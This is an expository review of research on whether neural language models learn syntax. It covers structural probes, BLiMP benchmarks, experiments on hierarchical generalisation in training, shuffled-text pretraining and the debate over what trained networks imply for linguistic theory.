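Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results for transformers from 25 articles. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for argument structure, quantifiers, words like *ever* and several other phenomena in which syntax interacts with meaning. Ellipsis was an exception, perhaps because BLiMP includes only a few easy cases. Results from 76 other studies, covering 113 languages, show a similar but less clear pattern. The best model matched or exceeded people in 7 of 11 categories. Models that did well on one phenomenon tended to do well on the others.

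### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If the tree in a model's vectors guides its grammatical choices, models from which probes recover more accurate trees should pass more BLiMP items. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this prediction on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained three probes on parsed newspaper text. The first was the structural probe, and the second also estimated tree distances but could only rotate the vector space and rescale its axes. The third predicted each word's head, which also gives the direction of each link. The researchers then applied the probes to the grammatical BLiMP sentences and recorded the percentage of correct links.

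A model with better vectors in general might score higher on both the probes and BLiMP, even if its trees had no effect on its choices. The study therefore added a control probe that had nothing to do with syntax. This probe predicted how far apart two words of the same class lie in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The researchers then fitted

*BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × attachment score + β₂ × control score*

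both with and without the control score. The table gives the results without it. A *p*-value is the probability of a relation at least this strong arising by chance, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Probe, after *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* | Slope, all of BLiMP | *p*, all of BLiMP | *p*, reflexive agreement | *p*, subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.019 | 1.0 |
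| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with an attachment score ten points higher had an accuracy about 1.3 points higher. No probe's score was significantly related to overall accuracy. When the 13 phenomena were tested separately, only accuracy on reflexive agreement was significantly related to a probe's score, and the relation remained significant when the control score was included.

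However, the control probe by itself significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as *broke* and *broken*, although distances between GloVe vectors have no obvious connection with these forms. A significant result on a single phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that trees matter.

It is also odd that reflexive agreement was the one phenomenon that tree quality seemed to predict, because a model can handle it without a tree. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that only one noun comes before the reflexive in these BLiMP items.

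An attachment score counts every link in a sentence, but most links are irrelevant to the grammatical contrast that a test item measures. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, where the ungrammatical version has *aggravates*, the critical link joins *prints* to *aggravate*. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* looked for such links in four difficult sets of items, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions with gaps. In three of the four sets, finding the link and passing the item coincided only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

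This figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 items and the probe finds the critical link in 50. The two results agree on 60 items if all ten of the model's failures occur where the probe missed the link, and on 40 if they all occur where it found the link. The match rate must therefore fall between 40% and 60%, even if the model fails only where the probe missed the link.

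A further analysis avoids this problem by comparing the attachment scores of the sentences each model passed with those of the sentences it failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the sentences they passed.

### How much the negative result rules out

The comparison across models could have missed a moderate relation. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models only a correlation above about 0.35 is statistically significant. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 0.6. Several models also belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

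A narrow range of probe scores would make a relation harder to detect. If the correlation is *r* among all models, but the tested models have only a fraction *u* of the full spread in probe scores, the expected correlation is

*r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)*

For *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, this gives 0.35, at the threshold. However, a narrow range does not explain why the slope for subject–verb agreement was slightly negative with all three probes. It also does not affect the comparison of passed and failed sentences within a single model.

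Another possible weakness is that the researchers trained the probes and chose their layers on newspaper text. The probes recovered a similar share of links in BLiMP sentences, so they transferred reasonably well. But the layer with the best trees overall may not be the one that matters for a particular choice. Lasri and colleagues found, for instance, that the layers that matter for agreement in BERT differ between the subject and the verb.

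The probe may also miss a link that the model represents, especially in difficult agreement items, where other words separate the subject from its verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes lose accuracy as the linear distance between two words grows.

A model may not need to represent trees to do well on BLiMP. According to Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, the subject is directly next to the verb in four of the benchmark's six types of subject–verb agreement. In the other two, a noun intervenes, but the subject is always the first noun, so a model that made every verb agree with the first noun would pass all six. The researchers consider about half of BLiMP's 67 types uninformative for reasons like these. On about a third of the types, simple models limited to short word sequences did better than BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same child-directed speech.

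If models rely on such shortcuts, their BLiMP scores should not depend much on the syntax trees they encode, however well a probe measures those trees. But the scores would then also be poor evidence of syntactic knowledge. GPT-2, at least, does not simply make the verb agree with the first noun, because an attractor lowered its accuracy by 22 points.

Tree scores may also be the wrong internal measure to compare with BLiMP. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for grammaticality itself in 25 models. They subtracted the average vector for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and used the difference to classify new sentences. This direction worked across many grammatical phenomena and, to some extent, across languages. Probes did no better than ones trained on shuffled labels at the word just before a sentence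 became ungrammatical, as expected, since the error had not yet appeared. The vectors therefore contain information about many grammatical errors, but without an intervention we don't know whether the model uses this direction.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave?

In the 32-model study, the probes recovered trees, while the behavioural test compared sentence probabilities. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, gave the probe and the model the same two-way choice. In *John told Mary to leave*, Mary leaves (object control), while in *John promised Mary to leave*, John does (subject control). Choosing the noun nearest to *leave* gives the right answer for *told* but the wrong one for *promised*.

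The test has 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. Half of them have subject control, with verbs like *promised*. Lu and colleagues measured three levels of access to the right answer. The largest gap appeared when Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, answered questions about the subject-control sentences.

| Level of access, after Lu and colleagues | Method | Correct |
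|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Compare the probabilities of the two names as answers to a question | 25.0% |
| Readout | Apply the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers | 66.7% |
| Probe | Train a linear classifier on the vectors of the nouns and the second verb | 90.3% |

None of the seven models reversed this order when results were averaged over languages and sentence types. The gap also persisted in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which chose the correct one of two paraphrases for 95.8% of sentences with object control but only 58.3% of those with subject control, while the probe reached 100% on both. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who leaves but tend to choose the nearest noun when they answer.

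The order of the three levels partly results from how they are scored. Behaviour is an average over two tasks, whereas the readout score comes from the best layer and the probe score from the best combination of layer and word positions. With 48 items, the best of 20 independent random guessers would be expected to score about 63%, and two of the seven models had probe scores no higher than that. The sample is also small, since the 25% represents 6 correct answers out of 24.

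More seriously, the probe could learn which verbs go with which answer. All eight German sentences with subject control use the same verb, *versprach* ("promised"), so holding out one sentence still left seven with that verb for training. When Lu and colleagues held out every sentence with a given verb, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, no better than guessing. The study's largest gap is therefore not evidence that the small model represents who leaves.

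The 14-billion-parameter model passed this check. Its probe scored 98.6% on subject control with single sentences held out and 97.2% with whole verbs held out. But the model's low behavioural score is doubtful. When Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, the model answered 94% to 96% of subject-control items correctly, slightly more than for object control. A third format, without this averaging, still gave only 50%. The large gap between this model's probe and behavioural scores therefore seems to depend on the question format.

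The models also don't all favour the nearest noun. The small Qwen model without instruction training got 71% of the subject-control questions right but only 38% of the object-control ones, the opposite of what a preference for the nearest noun would produce.

Interventions on the small instructed model also suggest that the probe's direction is not the one the model uses. Pushing the hidden states along that direction corrected none of its 18 wrong answers. Replacing its hidden states with those from a similar sentence that it had answered correctly helped, but most strongly ten layers after the probe's best layer. In two models without instruction training, the replacement worked best at or next to the probe's best layer.

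### What a gap can mean

When a probe succeeds and the model fails, the model may contain the information but not use it. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, for example, the long-range units usually stored the correct grammatical number even when the model chose the wrong verb form. Before accepting this explanation, researchers must check that the probe measures the intended property and that the behavioural test is fair.

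*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) describes a gap that disappeared under such a check. *Caused the car to stop* suggests less direct causation than *stopped the car*, and a probe distinguished such pairs with 97% to 100% accuracy. But probes were also 87.5% to 97.5% accurate with sentences like *The chef wanted the butter to melt*, which do not suggest indirect causation. The original probe had mostly detected whether a sentence contained a second clause. Selectivity would not reveal this confusion, because both properties are real properties of the sentences.

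When the model succeeds and the probe fails, the structure may be in another layer or in a form that a linear map can't recover. The model may also have found the answer without using the structure. To separate these explanations, researchers need sentences in which shortcuts give the wrong answer. In *The boy thinks the keys to the cabinet are old*, the first noun and the nearest noun before the verb *are* are both singular, so a model that relied on either would choose *is*. If a model reliably chose *are* in such sentences while the probe missed the link between *keys* and *are*, the probe would be the more likely source of the error. Swapping the number information at *keys* could then show whether the model's choice depends on that noun.

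## Experiments on how syntactic structure forms in training

Researchers cannot tell from a finished network which part of its training made it sensitive to structure, so they train many networks themselves and vary the data, the task or the length of training. They can also exclude from the training data all sentences in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut and the grammatical rule then fit the data equally well, and testing the network on the excluded sentences shows which one it learned.

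### Two rules for the same examples

English turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so *The newts do see my yak* becomes *Do the newts see my yak?* Two rules would produce this result. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main verb, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both also give the right question for *The newts do see my yak who does fly*. They differ when the relative clause belongs to the subject:

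| Rule | Question formed from *The newts who don't fly do see my yak* |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |
| Linear | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? |

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent encoder-decoder networks on questions that fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule. The networks also had to copy statements, including some with a relative clause on the subject, so they had seen such sentences but never the questions formed from them. A second task was to change the past tense to the present, and its training examples also fit both rules. The rules differ on sentences like *My zebra by the yaks swam*, where the hierarchical rule gives *swims*, which agrees with the subject, and the linear rule gives *swim*, which agrees with the nearest noun.

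The table shows how often the networks followed the hierarchical rule on the missing sentences. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs.

| Network, after McCoy and colleagues (2020) | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU without attention, with brackets marking the parse in the text | 35% | 0% |
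| Tree-shaped network, correct parse trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped network, the same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

The GRU with attention seems biased toward the hierarchical rule for questions, but it scored zero on tense, so it has no general bias toward hierarchical rules. Details with no obvious connection to grammar also affected the scores. One type of network scored from 17% to 90% on questions, depending on the random seed that set its starting weights and the order of the examples. Keeping an LSTM's memory values within fixed bounds raised its score from 5% to 43%, perhaps because unbounded values make it easier to count words and so to track linear position.

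Only the network built around the correct trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It could also learn the linear rule perfectly from examples that required it, so its design favored the hierarchical rule without ruling out the linear one. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a general preference for hierarchical rules may require syntactic structure in the network's design. Later experiments, mostly with transformers, showed that this preference can develop without such built-in structure.

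### Rules that appear late in training

Earlier studies of transformers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformer language models on the same two tasks for much longer. At the usual stopping point, average accuracy on the missing sentences was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, it had risen to roughly 90% and 80%, although accuracy on familiar sentences had been close to perfect for most of training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

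Depth also mattered, as most runs succeeded with an intermediate number of layers but few did with very few or very many. To find out what set the successful networks apart, Murty and colleagues measured how closely each network's computation could be approximated by one that combines words step by step along a tree. Networks of the most successful depth had the most tree-like computations. But in all the networks, including those that failed on the missing sentences, the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct parses. A network can therefore contain a recognisable parse tree and still apply the linear rule, which may help explain why tree quality predicts grammatical accuracy poorly across models.

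The averages also hide large differences between runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 networks for each combination of model size and data, and describes the scores on the missing questions as bimodal, meaning that they cluster around two values. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that some runs settle on the hierarchical rule, some settle on the linear one, and others keep switching between the two. Accuracy on familiar sentences is stable in all of these runs, so it does not reveal the switching.

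Both papers also varied the statements that accompany the questions. Statements with a clause in the middle, like *The newts who don't fly do see my yak*, push networks towards the hierarchical rule, while statements with the clause at the end push them towards the linear one. Since the questions fit both rules in each case, a network's preference between the rules can come from other sentences in its training data.

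### Why predicting every word favours structure

The transformers that had failed the question test differed from those of Murty and colleagues in more than training time. They had learned to produce a question from a given statement, whereas a language model also learns to predict the statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether this matters. For *my walrus does move the dogs that do wait* and its question, the text has 21 tokens, including punctuation and a marker between the two sentences. A language model minimises

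*−Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)* for *i* from 1 to 21

while a standard encoder-decoder minimises only the terms from 12 to 21, which belong to the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including forming questions in German and passives in English. Nearly all the networks did well on the kinds of sentences they were trained on, but only language modelling led to high accuracy in every task on the kinds left out of training. On English questions, the language models averaged about 75% over five runs, and some reached 100%. The next-best objective used the same network design but trained it to predict only the words of the question. It matched language modelling on German questions and passives in some settings, but reached at most 60% on English questions.

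The training objective also explains part of the earlier result for recurrent networks. A GRU trained as a language model followed the hierarchical rule for questions, but one trained as an encoder-decoder did not. So the training task affects what a network learns about grammar even when the sentences are the same, as it did for encoders trained to translate or to copy.

Ahuja and colleagues propose that the hierarchical rule wins because it belongs to a simpler account of the whole text. Moving the first auxiliary may be simpler than finding the main one, but a language model has to predict all the other words too. To make this precise, they compared grammars by their posterior probability, which rewards both a good fit to the data *D* and a short description of the grammar *G*:

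*p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G)*

Every extra symbol or rule in a grammar lowers its prior probability, *p(G)*. The study compared two handwritten grammars on the sentence patterns they share. Verbs agree with their subjects in the hierarchical grammar and with the nearest noun in the linear one. Two extreme grammars served as reference points, one that lists every pattern separately and one that allows any word class to follow any other.

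| Grammar, after Ahuja and colleagues | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The values are logarithms, so the one closest to zero is best. With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical one. A hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, whereas a linear grammar has to list its parts again in each position. With only 12 patterns, this reuse removes too few rules to matter, and the grammar without any structure scores best.

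As expected, transformers trained on sentences from the set with 120 patterns clearly preferred the hierarchical rule for agreement, while those trained on the set with 12 preferred neither rule. This supports the idea that hierarchical structure emerges when the data are varied enough for a hierarchical grammar to describe them more economically. The support is limited because the comparison covers only two data sets and one task, and a network could develop the same preference without comparing how economical the grammars are.

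The linear rule usually remains in the network after the hierarchical one becomes dominant. Ahuja and colleagues froze a language model partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule for only 30% of the missing questions, and searched for sets of attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set left a network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off another left one that always followed the linear rule. They could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, and both were usually still present at the end of training.

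The search used 100 of the missing questions, so it might have created the rules instead of finding them. This is unlikely, because the search failed on untrained networks and found no linear subnetwork in models that had also trained on 10,000 examples requiring the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on ambiguous data thus seem to learn both rules, which could explain why some runs switch between them.

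### Grammars whose trees are known

If the training text comes from an artificial grammar, researchers know the true tree and don't have to rely on an annotation scheme. The following grammar uses five rules from an example in Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), *Physics of Language Models*, with letters in place of their numbered symbols:

| Symbol | Can be replaced by |
|---|---|
| S | A A, or B C |
| A | 1 2 |
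| B | 1 2 1 |
| C | 2 2 1 |

The grammar generates two strings: *1 2 1 2*, which consists of two As, and *1 2 1 2 2 1*, which consists of a B and a C. Both start with the same four digits, but the digits belong to different constituents in each string, and a reader going from left to right cannot tell which constituents they belong to until after the fourth digit.

The full grammars have more of this ambiguity. The hardest have seven levels, with three symbols on each level below the top, and produce strings of up to 729 digits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models to predict the next digit and found that the models could usually complete a string grammatically. They then used a linear probe to predict which constituent contains each digit at each level. The probe could combine hidden states from the whole string, because the constituent that contains an early digit may depend on later digits.

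| Constituents, hardest grammar, after Allen-Zhu and Li | GPT-2 with relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (level 6) | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Middle (level 4) | 94.8% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Largest (level 2) | 93.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

GPT-2's hidden states contain nearly the entire tree. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns to restore hidden symbols, does as well as GPT-2 on small constituents, but on the largest it is only nine points better than an untrained network. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually restore a hidden digit from the 20 or so digits around it, without working out the larger structure. If so, networks learn as much of the tree as their training task requires.

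In GPT-2, the information about a constituent is located at or next to its last digit. After subtracting the average effect of distance on attention, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the last digit of a constituent attends most strongly to the ends of the nearest constituents. This resembles dynamic programming, a standard way to parse such strings, in which a program records which stretches form constituents and then joins neighbouring stretches. In *1 2 1 2 2 1*, it would record a B that ends at the third digit and a C that ends at the sixth, then look back from the sixth digit to the third and join them into an S. The attention pattern would support such a procedure, but dynamic programming can take a vast number of forms, and the pattern does not show which one GPT-2 uses, if any.

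Artificial grammars also show the order in which a network learns the levels of a tree. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from trees and controlled the distance over which symbols could influence each other. Their transformers learned short-range relations first, then added the longer-range levels one at a time. These models were encoders, like DeBERTa, yet their predictions were close to the best possible, so an encoder can learn a full hierarchy under suitable conditions.

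Unlike strings from such grammars, English sentences are short, and their word classes often reveal the constituent. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar derived from parsed English text. A network trained on English may therefore be less likely to develop a complete parsing procedure.

### When syntax appears in BERT

In BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular dependencies, such as the link from a verb to its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked these heads through training. They built dependency trees from the heads' attention weights and counted the correct links. In every run, the score rose abruptly at about the same point, as BERT's prediction error fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to rise sharply shortly afterwards.

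This order suggests that BERT needs the specialised heads for grammar, but both changes could have a common cause. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in training by adding a term to the quantity that BERT minimises:

*total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between syntactically linked words)*

A positive λ discourages this kind of attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages of three runs after 100,000 steps.

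| Attention between linked words, after Chen and colleagues | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging this attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention is necessary for complex grammar. This is better evidence than ablating a finished model, which might fail only because the rest of the network has come to depend on the missing part. But BERT still reached 67% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it can learn a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty also restricts access to the words that are most informative about each other's meaning, which may explain some of the lower accuracy.

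Encouraging syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made word prediction much worse. Among ordinary runs, the amount of syntactic attention was unrelated to ability. Models that started training without syntactic attention learned a different way of predicting words at about step 6,000, and Chen and colleagues infer that the two strategies compete. Briefly delaying syntactic attention let the alternative develop somewhat and slightly improved word prediction, though this advantage faded with longer training. After a long delay, the sudden rise in syntactic attention did not occur.

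### Sounds, words and sentences

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared when syntax and other kinds of linguistic structure form in training. They used the structural probe for each kind, changing only the distances it had to match. For vowels, the distance was the number of differences in how a speaker articulates them. For nouns, it was the number of links between them in WordNet, a database in which *cat* is below *animal*. For words in a sentence, it was the usual distance in the dependency tree.

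| Best rank correlation with the correct distances, after Orhan and colleagues | Vowels | Nouns | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, trained on English speech | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters, trained on text | not tested | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, trained on text | not tested | 0.41 | 0.82 |

In the speech model, vowel structure appeared first, then a weak structure among nouns, and then syntax. Each stage took roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Vowel structure emerged after about a billion words, counting repetitions, whereas children hear about ten million words in their first year. The models needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as children do.

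The place of nouns in this sequence is uncertain. Speech models trained on music or environmental sounds scored about as well on nouns as those trained on English, probably because related nouns can sound alike, as *dog* and *hunting dog* do. Orhan and colleagues therefore leave open whether word meaning or syntax comes first. A model can also score fairly well on syntax just by placing neighbouring words close together, and models trained on French, music or other sounds did no better than that. Only the models trained on English speech matched the dependency trees more closely than a simple chain of neighbours, so their syntax depends on exposure to English and not just on processing sound.

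### Training on shuffled text

If networks match grammar because they learn it from word order, a network trained on scrambled sentences should not match it. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on sentences shuffled so that no word kept its place. They then fine-tuned the model for a range of language tasks by training it further on labelled examples in normal word order. On average, it scored only 3.3 points below a model trained on normal text.

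The table compares four kinds of training text. The paraphrase task uses pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning because of word order. The last two columns show how often the model, without further training, preferred the grammatical word.

| Training text, after Sinha and colleagues | Paraphrases, after fine-tuning | Links found by a tree probe | Agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Constructed minimal pairs |
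|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.5% | 80.4% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Groups of up to four words shuffled | 94.3% | 78.0% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| Single words shuffled | 89.7% | 69.3% | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 58.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 50.1% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together, and that models can learn what a task requires about word order during fine-tuning. Consistent with this, accuracy on most tasks fell when they also shuffled the words in the fine-tuning examples.

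The probe scores are more troubling for research on syntax. A probe found 74.2% of links in a model trained only on words drawn at random. This nonlinear probe had learned from thousands of parsed sentences in normal order, so much of that score must reflect what the probe itself learned. On the agreement tests, which involve no probe, models trained on shuffled text did far worse than those trained on normal text. The exception was the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, with scores of 68.7% for normal text and 68.1% for shuffled words, but those scores varied widely between runs.

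In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into the smaller pieces that RoBERTa reads, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, neighbouring words also often ended up next to each other again by chance. Even text shuffled after the split contains a little information about order, because short and long sentences tend to use different words, which gives a model a clue about where a word can occur in a sentence.

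To show that the models had used such clues, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time with vectors from the normal model and 72% with vectors from the shuffled one. With vectors from a model trained on normal text without information about word positions, it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

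They also found tasks where shuffling does more harm. On six harder tests of language understanding, the shuffled model scored 8.1 points lower on average than the normal one. One type of question is who *he* refers to in *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*, which can't be answered without knowing who explained the theory to whom. On a large set of such questions, the normal model was right 62.9% of the time and the shuffled one 55.7%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

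A model might also work out the order from the words themselves. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put scrambled sentences back into their most likely order, which restored most or all of the accuracy lost to scrambling on standard tasks. But the most likely order can be wrong. Given the words of *The mouse chased the cat*, a model would probably reconstruct *The cat chased the mouse*. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that syntax concerns a sentence's actual order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled models on analogies and again found only slight differences. It notes that none of the proposed explanations has been widely validated.

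The two sides disagree less about grammar than about how to explain the high scores on other tasks. A model can do many of those tasks using only word co-occurrence and traces of local order, which can also help a probe find links between neighbouring words. But when another noun came between the subject and the verb, the model trained on shuffled words chose the right verb form only 59% of the time, so these cues are not enough for that kind of agreement.

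## What the findings say about human grammar

A network can learn to tell a verb's subject from other nouns without being given a grammar. What this implies about people depends on what we take a trained network to be. Some researchers treat it as a test of how much can be learned from text, others as a theory of grammar, others as a system for linguists to experiment on, and others as an engineering product with no bearing on human language.

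### Four views of a trained network

Noam Chomsky and linguists who follow him argue that children hear too few informative sentences to work out a grammar, so they must be born with a preference for certain kinds of rules. Networks offer a test of this argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, because nobody builds grammatical rules into them. Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that, to learn this, it was enough to have a general-purpose network, a simple learning rule that reduces prediction error, the capacity to track long-distance associations, and a corpus. Piantadosi adds that language models keep whole discourses coherent, a task that formal linguistic theories have not attempted.

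Linzen and Baroni draw the narrower conclusion that if a network masters a construction, a built-in rule such as Merge, Chomsky's operation for combining two elements into a larger unit, is not necessary for that ability. The network's success does not show that data alone were enough, because its design contributed too. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so every learner needs some bias to choose among them.

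Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni that makes this bias visible. They trained networks on only four examples:

*aabaa → b, bbabb → a, aaaaa → a, bbbbb → b*

One possible rule is to output the middle letter of the input, and another is to output the third letter. For the new input *aaabaaa*, the first rule gives *b* and the second gives *a*. Transformers and LSTMs with attention had a strong bias toward the middle letter, while convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention had one toward the third.

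Baroni proposes treating networks as linguistic theories. A theory of a language predicts which sentences its speakers accept, and so does a trained language model. But researchers rarely choose a network for linguistic reasons. Of 13 relevant papers at a 2018 workshop, 12 studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Two training runs of the same network can also produce different rules, which leaves it unclear what the "theory" predicts. Baroni expects networks to be most useful where rules are fuzzy, as in word formation or words with several related meanings, rather than for the agreement patterns that existing theories describe well.

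*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) rejects both the view that networks are uninformative about language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to 25 commentaries on that article, Futrell and Mahowald call linguistic theory the best available account of what speakers know. They use networks as model systems that show how a learner can acquire and represent grammatical structure, and so suggest hypotheses about the brain. They would consider it a striking victory for Chomsky's tradition if networks turned out to have learned its formal machinery. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) likewise holds that networks and that tradition are more compatible than they appear. Current probes can't settle whether networks have learned this machinery, because probe scores depend on the chosen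 formalism.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics". Their central argument concerns impossible languages, such as one with the rule "put the negation after the third word". They argue that rules in human languages refer to constituents and never to counted positions. If networks learn counting rules as easily as rules about constituents, their success with English can't explain why people speak the kinds of languages they do.

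### Training networks on impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered an English corpus in various ways and trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version. The table shows some of these changes applied to one sentence. In the last two rows, a separate marker *S* replaces the verb's singular ending.

| Language | Example |
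|---|---|
| English | He cleans the old wooden kitchen table |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He the wooden table cleans old kitchen |
| Full reversal | table kitchen wooden old the cleans He |
| Marker directly after the verb (control) | He clean S the old wooden kitchen table |
| Marker four words after the verb | He clean the old wooden kitchen S table |

They measured learning by perplexity. For a sentence *s* of *n* words,

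*perplexity = P(s)^(−1/n)*

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity was lower for English than for the languages with changed word order. It was highest for random shuffling, followed by shuffles fixed by sentence length, then shuffles within small windows. The differences from English were much smaller for reversed sentences and for the displaced marker. In a more specific test, the model predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb.

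Kallini and colleagues also swapped hidden states between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In all three marker languages, the number information was at the subject until about layer 3 and then moved to the last position before the marker. The control network learned this solution earlier in training than the others did. Probing for constituents also showed little difference between networks trained on English and those trained on the impossible languages.

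Tim Hunter has objected that the study by Kallini and colleagues does not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones. In the marker languages, for example, "directly after the verb" and "four words after the verb" both specify a linear distance, so the result may reflect a preference for short distances. Kallini and colleagues themselves suggest that the relevant bias is information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to appear close together.

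Perplexity has a further limitation as a test. Suppose a rule *f* turns every English sentence into a sentence of the same length, and can be undone. The new sentence then has exactly the probability of the old one:

*P′(f(s)) = P(s)*

A learner that had fully mastered both languages would therefore have the same perplexity on both. Any gap reflects incomplete learning and should shrink as learning improves. Random shuffling is different because nobody can undo it. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them can add as much as 21.8 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. The poor score for random shuffling is therefore not evidence of a human-like bias, and Bolhuis and colleagues are right to set it aside.

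Later studies extended the test beyond English, with conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on matched texts in 12 languages, with about 10 million words for English. In 11 of them, the real language had lower perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate real languages from impossible ones across the whole set. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three.

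Yang and colleagues also tested noun phrases with word orders that no known language uses, although people might be able to learn them. A separate test of generalisation favoured the attested orders but perplexity did not, which suggests that the result depends on the measure.

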